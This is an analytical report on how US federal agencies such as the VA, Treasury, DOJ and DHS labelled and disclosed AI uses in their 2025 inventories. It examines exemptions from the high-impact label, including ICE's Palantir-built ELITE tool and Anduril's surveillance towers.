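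If the model misses a theft, a veteran loses a payment, at least until the VA replaces it. A false alarm could also harm the veteran if the VA holds the money or sends it to an account the veteran has closed. OMB presumes that fraud detection in benefits is high-impact, but Thomas described the model to Congress without reporting any test of its accuracy or any way for a veteran to contest a flag.

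Fraud tools that don't use AI fall outside the inventory. The VA is developing a tool to find organized groups that submit fraudulent medical questionnaires to support disability claims. The VA told Small Wars Journal that "This is not an AI tool" because it relies on manual data entry and analysis, and that it will not change how the VA decides claims. If that is right, OMB's AI safeguards do not apply, even though a pattern found by hand could bring an honest doctor or veteran under suspicion just as one found by a model could.

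#### Treasury

The Treasury Department handles payments for much of the government, so its fraud checks can affect people who receive money from many programs. It credited AI tools with preventing $1 billion of fraud in 2024, Gizmodo reported, and counted $4 billion in fraudulent payments prevented or recovered overall. GAO estimates that the government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud, so the case for better detection is strong.

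Treasury's $1 billion total does not measure how often the department stops legitimate payments by mistake or how quickly it releases them. The total would be the same even if the system also delayed thousands of legitimate payments. Fraud models of this kind use bank details, home and IP addresses, usernames and demographic information, according to Gizmodo. Someone who has just moved house and changed banks could resemble a thief in such data.

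### The VA's missing answers

The VA's 2025 inventory, as first published in January 2026, disclosed much less about some tools than its 2024 inventory had. Das and colleagues found that agencies across the government left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 deployed high-impact uses, 94 of them at the VA. The VA also left every answer on operator training blank. In 2024 it had stated for nearly every use whether it involved personal information, but in 2025 it skipped that question for all 159 entries that had to answer it.

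One of the affected entries is the Care Assessment Needs score, which estimates how likely a VA patient is to be hospitalized or die. In 2024 the VA listed the data behind the score, including medical conditions, laboratory results, medications and social history, and named race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status as inputs. In 2025 it left the questions about data, demographic variables and personal information blank. The 2024 answers were flawed, since the VA wrote that the score involved no personally identifiable information even though it was built on patients' medical records. But outsiders could learn from those answers that race might affect the score and that it was worth testing for bias.

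Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the 2024 memo, told FedScoop that she was "a little disappointed" in the 2025 inventory and singled out the VA. She said the department might still be taking the same care without publishing the details, but the missing information gave her "a lot less confidence" that it was.

The VA later filled many of the gaps. Around the April 2026 deadline, it uploaded a new version of its inventory that answered the nine risk-management questions for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. It moved four others out of deployment, which exempted them from those questions. The two groups total 94, which is also the number of VA entries with no stated impacts, so the department had probably left that question blank for every deployed high-impact use.

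The update at least partly supports Friedler's more charitable explanation. The VA could hardly have completed all of this work in a few weeks, so some safeguards probably existed in January. Staff may also have done much of the paperwork only as the deadline approached. The nine questions do not cover data sources or demographic variables, so answering them would not have restored the information the Care Assessment Needs entry lost.

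In July 2026, Thomas testified that the VA had included all required information in its 2025 inventory. Das and colleagues counted blanks in OMB's combined file, which conflicts with that testimony unless GAO checked the later version.

The VA told FedScoop it had complied with OMB's requirements. Its press secretary, Quinn Slaven, told Military Times that the department continuously monitors deployed high-impact uses and discontinues any it cannot bring into compliance. GAO officials, speaking about AI oversight in general, told the same outlet that their principle was "Show me, don't just tell me". VA staff had expressed a similar view about the department's 2024 inventory, describing documentation "as a form of accountability".

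Chris Macinkowicz of the Veterans of Foreign Wars asked that the VA recheck its tools' accuracy a month, six months and a year after deployment. The inventory would not show whether the VA had done so, because its question about monitoring is multiple choice.

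## Which uses escaped the high-impact label, and were the reasons sound?

Most uses that agencies had flagged in 2024 kept an equivalent label in 2025. Das and colleagues found this by matching individual uses across the two inventories, which was laborious because the 2024 file has no identification numbers and agencies often rename their tools. They first paired entries from the same agency with identical or nearly identical titles. For the rest, they scored every possible pair on how similar the titles, descriptions and bureaus were, with the title counting for 72% of the score. They used an algorithm to find the best one-to-one pairs, and Das checked 186 of these by hand and accepted 170. In total they linked 1,332 uses.

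| Label in 2024 | High-impact in 2025 | Presumed high-impact but determined not | Not high-impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights-impacting only (102) | 78 | 14 | 10 |
| Safety-impacting only (17) | 11 | 2 | 4 |
| Both (153) | 139 | 0 | 14 |
| All flagged uses (272) | 228 | 16 | 28 |
| Neither (1,045) | 13 | 44 | 902 |

(Agencies gave no 2025 label for the other 86 uses in the last row.)

About one in six flagged uses (44 of 272) lost the label that triggers the safeguards. Uses marked only as rights-impacting lost it more often (24 of 102) than those marked as both rights-impacting and safety-impacting (14 of 153).

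Some uses moved in the other direction. Of the uses with neither label in 2024, agencies called 13 high-impact in 2025 and 44 "presumed high-impact but determined not". These 44 uses had avoided the safeguards in 2024 too, but agencies now had to publish a reason. They make up most of the 61 matched uses with the new label, so agencies did not mainly use it to exempt uses they had previously flagged.

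Agencies did not have to give a reason when they labeled a use directly as "not high-impact", and they gave none for 18 of the 28 uses labeled this way, including all of the VA's.

These figures cover only the uses that Das and colleagues could trace. About 80 of the 351 uses flagged in 2024 have no match in 2025, and agencies may have retired, merged or renamed them. The matches also depend on thresholds the researchers chose, since no benchmark exists for this task. They used the April 2026 files, which predate DHS's July revision, and relied on agencies' own descriptions. This evidence can show that a label changed, but not whether staff began using the tool differently.

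### Template reasons

Agencies determined that 110 uses they had presumed high-impact were not, and gave reasons for 109 of them. Das and colleagues found only 69 distinct texts among those reasons. DOJ used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries. It begins "Does not produce an output that serves as a principal basis for decisions" and then repeats the rest of OMB's definition. It contains no facts about any of the 32 tools or what else staff consult when using them.

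One of the 32 is LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial service for searching public records. DOJ classified it as rights-impacting in 2024 and later as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, though it described the outputs identically in both years. DOJ left the impact assessment question blank in 2024, and under the new classification it no longer had to answer.

DOJ may be right about Accurint, since a records search might give an investigator only an old address to check. But the principal-basis test was already part of the 2024 definition, so the new memo doesn't obviously explain the change. OMB did narrow its presumption in 2025, and DOJ may have been relying on that, but it didn't make that clear in its explanation.

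Other agencies gave more specific reasons, though not always more convincing ones. DHS wrote that officers could use one tool's results only as investigative leads, but didn't explain how analysts weigh a match. CBP wrote that its facial matching for airline check-in was optional for travelers, which addresses consent but not what happens after a match. For several entries, the Energy Department wrote that it had not yet determined the impact, which is a reason to keep presuming those uses are high-impact.

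### ELITE

DHS exempted nearly half of the 97 uses that it labeled or presumed high-impact. In January 2026 it had 51 active high-impact uses, 46 that it presumed high-impact but determined were not, and 108 that were not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). DHS and DOJ together account for about 70% of such exemptions across the government.

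The most disputed of the 46 is Enhanced Lead Identification & Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE), which the data analysis company Palantir built for ICE. DHS wrote that ELITE uses generative AI to help officers extract information from records such as rap sheets and warrants. DHS determined that the tool was not high-impact because its "outputs are limited to normalized address data", meaning addresses in a standard format. According to EconoTimes, DHS added in the updated entry that officers review and validate leads before deciding what action to take.

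Palantir's user guide for ELITE describes much more than address formatting. An officer can fill a map with potential deportation targets, open a dossier on each person and see a "confidence score" for their address, according to 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* (2026), which published a version of the leaked guide. The addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services, among other sources. IBTimes UK quotes the guide's description of ELITE as "a targeting tool" for finding and prioritizing "high-value targets".

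404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, the January 2026 article that revealed the tool, cites sworn testimony from an ICE official to support its finding that the agency uses the tool to look for places where many people it might detain could be living. *Repression as a service* (Skinner, 2026) quotes the official as saying that officers would go to "a more dense population" rather than a house with a single pin and a 10 percent chance that the person lived there. It also quotes a warning from Palantir that the software is not for "mass prioritization of locations", which is close to what the official described.

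The testimony comes from *M-J-M-A- v. Wamsley*, a challenge to warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon. On February 27, 2026, US District Judge Mustafa Kasubhai granted a preliminary injunction, finding that ICE had probably made unlawful arrests without properly assessing whether people would escape before officers could get a warrant. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that he found ELITE's map plotted people with an "immigration nexus", which could mean little more than past contact with the immigration authorities. Even naturalized citizens could have one. Kasubhai also highlighted testimony that ELITE's leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate".

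It is less clear how much ELITE contributed to the arrests in the case. An officer called the apartment complex the team watched "target rich", and *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) connects that phrase with ELITE. In Biometric Update's account, though, the officer meant that several vehicles there had owners with a criminal or immigration nexus. Officers found those owners by running license plates through a database. The testimony that ICE uses ELITE to choose areas is stronger evidence than this one operation.

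DHS's description and the testimony could both be accurate. DHS may count only the generative AI that reads documents as the "AI", and treat the map, dossiers and scores as ordinary software. The AI's output would then be an address, as DHS wrote. But officers act on that address, so it could still be a principal basis for a visit. Suppose the AI extracts an apartment number from a ten-year-old arrest record and ELITE puts a pin there, but the man has moved out and another family has moved in. If his pin is one of a dozen in the building, it helps bring officers to the parking lot, where they may stop the new tenant.

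DHS's reason is therefore inadequate. DHS would need to explain what the confidence score is based on and whether officers use the map to choose areas. ICE might still be able to show that its officers confirm each address with other evidence before they act.

Other safeguards are hard to find. Loftus (2026) reports in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that DHS never published a privacy impact assessment for ELITE. Five ICE officials told Loftus that the app is standard on deportation officers' phones, and one officer hired in the recent surge said new staff could use it before their background checks were complete. DHS and Palantir did not respond to Loftus.

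Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues suggest that ELITE may fall under the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act, though they consider it unsettled whether the tool is a "matching program" as the law defines it. The Act requires agencies to have a formal agreement to match their records and to give people a chance to verify the information before acting against them. The researchers found no public sign of either. Just Futures Law has sued ICE for records about the tool, according to 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE*.

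ICE may also be expanding the data in ELITE. *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery* (Kimery, 2026) reports that ICE records show plans to move voter data, enriched with other information, into the system. If that happened, a determination based on address extraction would need to be reviewed.

### Surveillance towers

DHS also exempted the Autonomous Surveillance Tower, made by the defense company Anduril. The tower's AI scans camera images for people, vehicles and animals, and alerts border agents when it identifies something as a person. DHS reasoned that the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item" of a kind it has learned to recognize.

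Froude (2026) replies in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where armed officers go. If so, an alert would be a principal basis for sending them, and the encounter could have a significant effect on a migrant.

DHS has a better case here than it does for ELITE. A tower detects that someone is there but doesn't identify the person or indicate whether they have broken the law, and an agent can check the alert by looking. An alert from a simple motion sensor could lead agents to the same spot. Still, Froude is right that the definition covers "actions" as well as decisions, and sending agents is an action. DHS did not address that point.

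### Does human review make a use low-impact?

Agencies usually defend withholding the high-impact label by saying that a person makes the decision, and OMB's footnote about AI in sensitive areas gives them some support. They also have a practical reason to limit the label. If every search tool an investigator opened were high-impact, agencies would have to write impact assessments for hundreds of minor uses and might give less attention to the dangerous ones.

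The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, gives the fullest version of this defense. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, accepts that human oversight alone does not exempt a use from the high-impact label. He says the exemption depends on whether an official's independent review supplies "the decision's own justification".

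Under OPM's reading, an AI summary of a job application is generally not a principal basis for the decision if the official reads the application itself, decides on that evidence and cites it, and would have reached the same result without the summary. If officials approve the AI's conclusions without checking the record, the agency must treat the use as high-impact "notwithstanding the nominal review step". Kupor advises particular care with recommendations to reject someone. If the official only restates the AI's rationale, the use is high-impact.

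OPM developed this reading in consultation with OMB. It covers only hiring and is not an official OMB determination, but nothing in its reasoning is specific to hiring, and many of the law enforcement exemptions would look weak under it. OPM expects "a documented factual basis" for overcoming the presumption. DOJ's published sentence gives none, although DOJ may have fuller paperwork internally. An ICE officer who checks an address against a recent lease could pass OPM's test, but it is harder to see how an officer who picks a neighborhood because it has the most pins on the map could, since the map itself is the justification for the choice.

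Critics object to the principal-basis test itself. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that it was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler told FedScoop that the wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She argued that high-impact AI usually informs a person's decision, so it is hard to tell whether its output is a principal basis. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is "part of the decision-making process".

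Friedler's question would be easier to answer, and it would extend the high-impact label to ELITE, Accurint and the towers. The label would also cover many harmless tools, such as software that makes scanned case files searchable, and these would face the same requirements unless OMB set lighter ones for them.

Froude, a research analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, goes further and rejects the idea of independent review. She argues that an AI system has already chosen its sources, left things out and framed the result before anyone reads it, and that the reader cannot undo having seen it. The output becomes part of the basis for what the reader does next, even if they believe their judgment is independent.

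This shows that AI influences decisions, but an output has to do more than influence a decision to be a principal basis for it. An officer who reads a summary and then the whole file may be slightly biased by the summary but still decide mainly on the file. Froude's argument is strongest where the officer can't see what the AI left out. Someone reviewing a list of leads can reject a bad one, but can't tell who was wrongly left off the list or whom the officers would have investigated without it.

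Froude also overstates how much DHS has avoided when she writes that the department declined to classify its AI immigration enforcement tools as high-impact and so escapes the requirements altogether. DHS gave that label to some of its most controversial tools, including Mobile Fortify and the Hurricane Score. Its treatment of the Hurricane Score also undermines its reasoning on ELITE, because DHS described the score as one of many factors officers considered and still labeled it high-impact.

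How well human review works also depends on the reviewers' training and the time pressure they face. Das and colleagues found that only 18.1% of deployed high-impact uses had established operator training, mostly at DHS and SSA, and that none of those entries explained what operators learn about overriding the AI. Agencies don't have to answer the training question for uses they have exempted, even though human review is often their reason for the exemption. Arrest targets also give officers little reason to spend time trying to disprove a lead. In the Oregon case, an ICE agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day, according to Biometric Update.

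### DHS's changes in July 2026

DHS changed several labels when it posted its revised inventory in July, and FedScoop compared the two versions.

- **Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity:** CBP moved it from high-impact to presumed high-impact but determined not. It gave no reason and erased its earlier answers about safeguards.
- **Consular Consolidated Database:** DHS made the same change but gave a reason. It wrote that the tool is an advanced search function for visa applicants' data and not a principal basis for any decision. Immigration officers use the tool's facial recognition to detect fraud.
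- **License Plate Capture and Analysis:** ICE kept the high-impact label but moved the tool back to a pilot, without explanation, and deleted its safeguard answers.
- **Answer Engine:** The Transportation Security Administration raised this screening tool to high-impact and described its safeguards, but marked an appeal process as not applicable.

CBP's change is the hardest to defend, because OMB requires a published justification for this kind of determination. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it possibly "the most troubling entry in the set", because CBP had done the work and then deleted the evidence. Outsiders can at least dispute the reason given for the Consular Consolidated Database, for example by asking what an officer does when a face search suggests that an applicant has used another name.

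The license plate tool had been operational since September 2025, and ICE had previously answered "in-progress" for every safeguard. ICE may have cut the tool back to a trial small enough for OMB's pilot exemption, but it did not say so. If officers kept using it as before, the new status would have removed the safeguard requirements without reducing the risk.

ICE also disclosed that a high-impact translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025. In January it had listed the tool as not yet deployed. Bowman praised the detail in the new entry but objected that the public had learned of the tool's use a year late.

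In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had fallen short of even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. According to EconoTimes, they think the inventory has too little detail for the public to assess the risks of specific systems. The updated entry for Mobile Fortify supports them. In it, ICE now says it has established "sufficient monitoring protocols" but gives no results from the monitoring. DHS does not appear to have replied publicly to their critique.

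### The power to waive DHS's own rules

A DHS use without the high-impact label must still follow the department's internal AI policy, Directive 139-08. According to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026), DHS revised the directive in September 2026, and its chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in it. That includes its bans on certain uses, such as improper "systemic or large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals".

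Bowman told Wilkinson that a rule with a built-in waiver is not a rule. He objected that waivers need no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, require no notice to Congress or the public, and never expire. Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but Rachel Levinson-Waldman, one of the two Brennan Center authors, expects that any competent chief AI officer could explain away a conflict.

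That condition should still give high-impact uses some protection. OMB's memo is government-wide policy, so a waiver of its minimum practices should have to meet OMB's own conditions for waivers. Those practices do not apply to exempted tools such as ELITE, so the new power could remove rules for these tools that OMB's memo would not replace.

A $125 million contract that ICE awarded to Thomson Reuters Special Services in September may soon test the ban on large-scale monitoring. The services would make it possible to monitor 1 million people and identify potentially criminal behavior before it happens. An ICE spokesperson told Wilkinson that the agency would assess whether any AI used under the contract was consistent with the directive. If the agency found a conflict, the chief AI officer could waive the ban.
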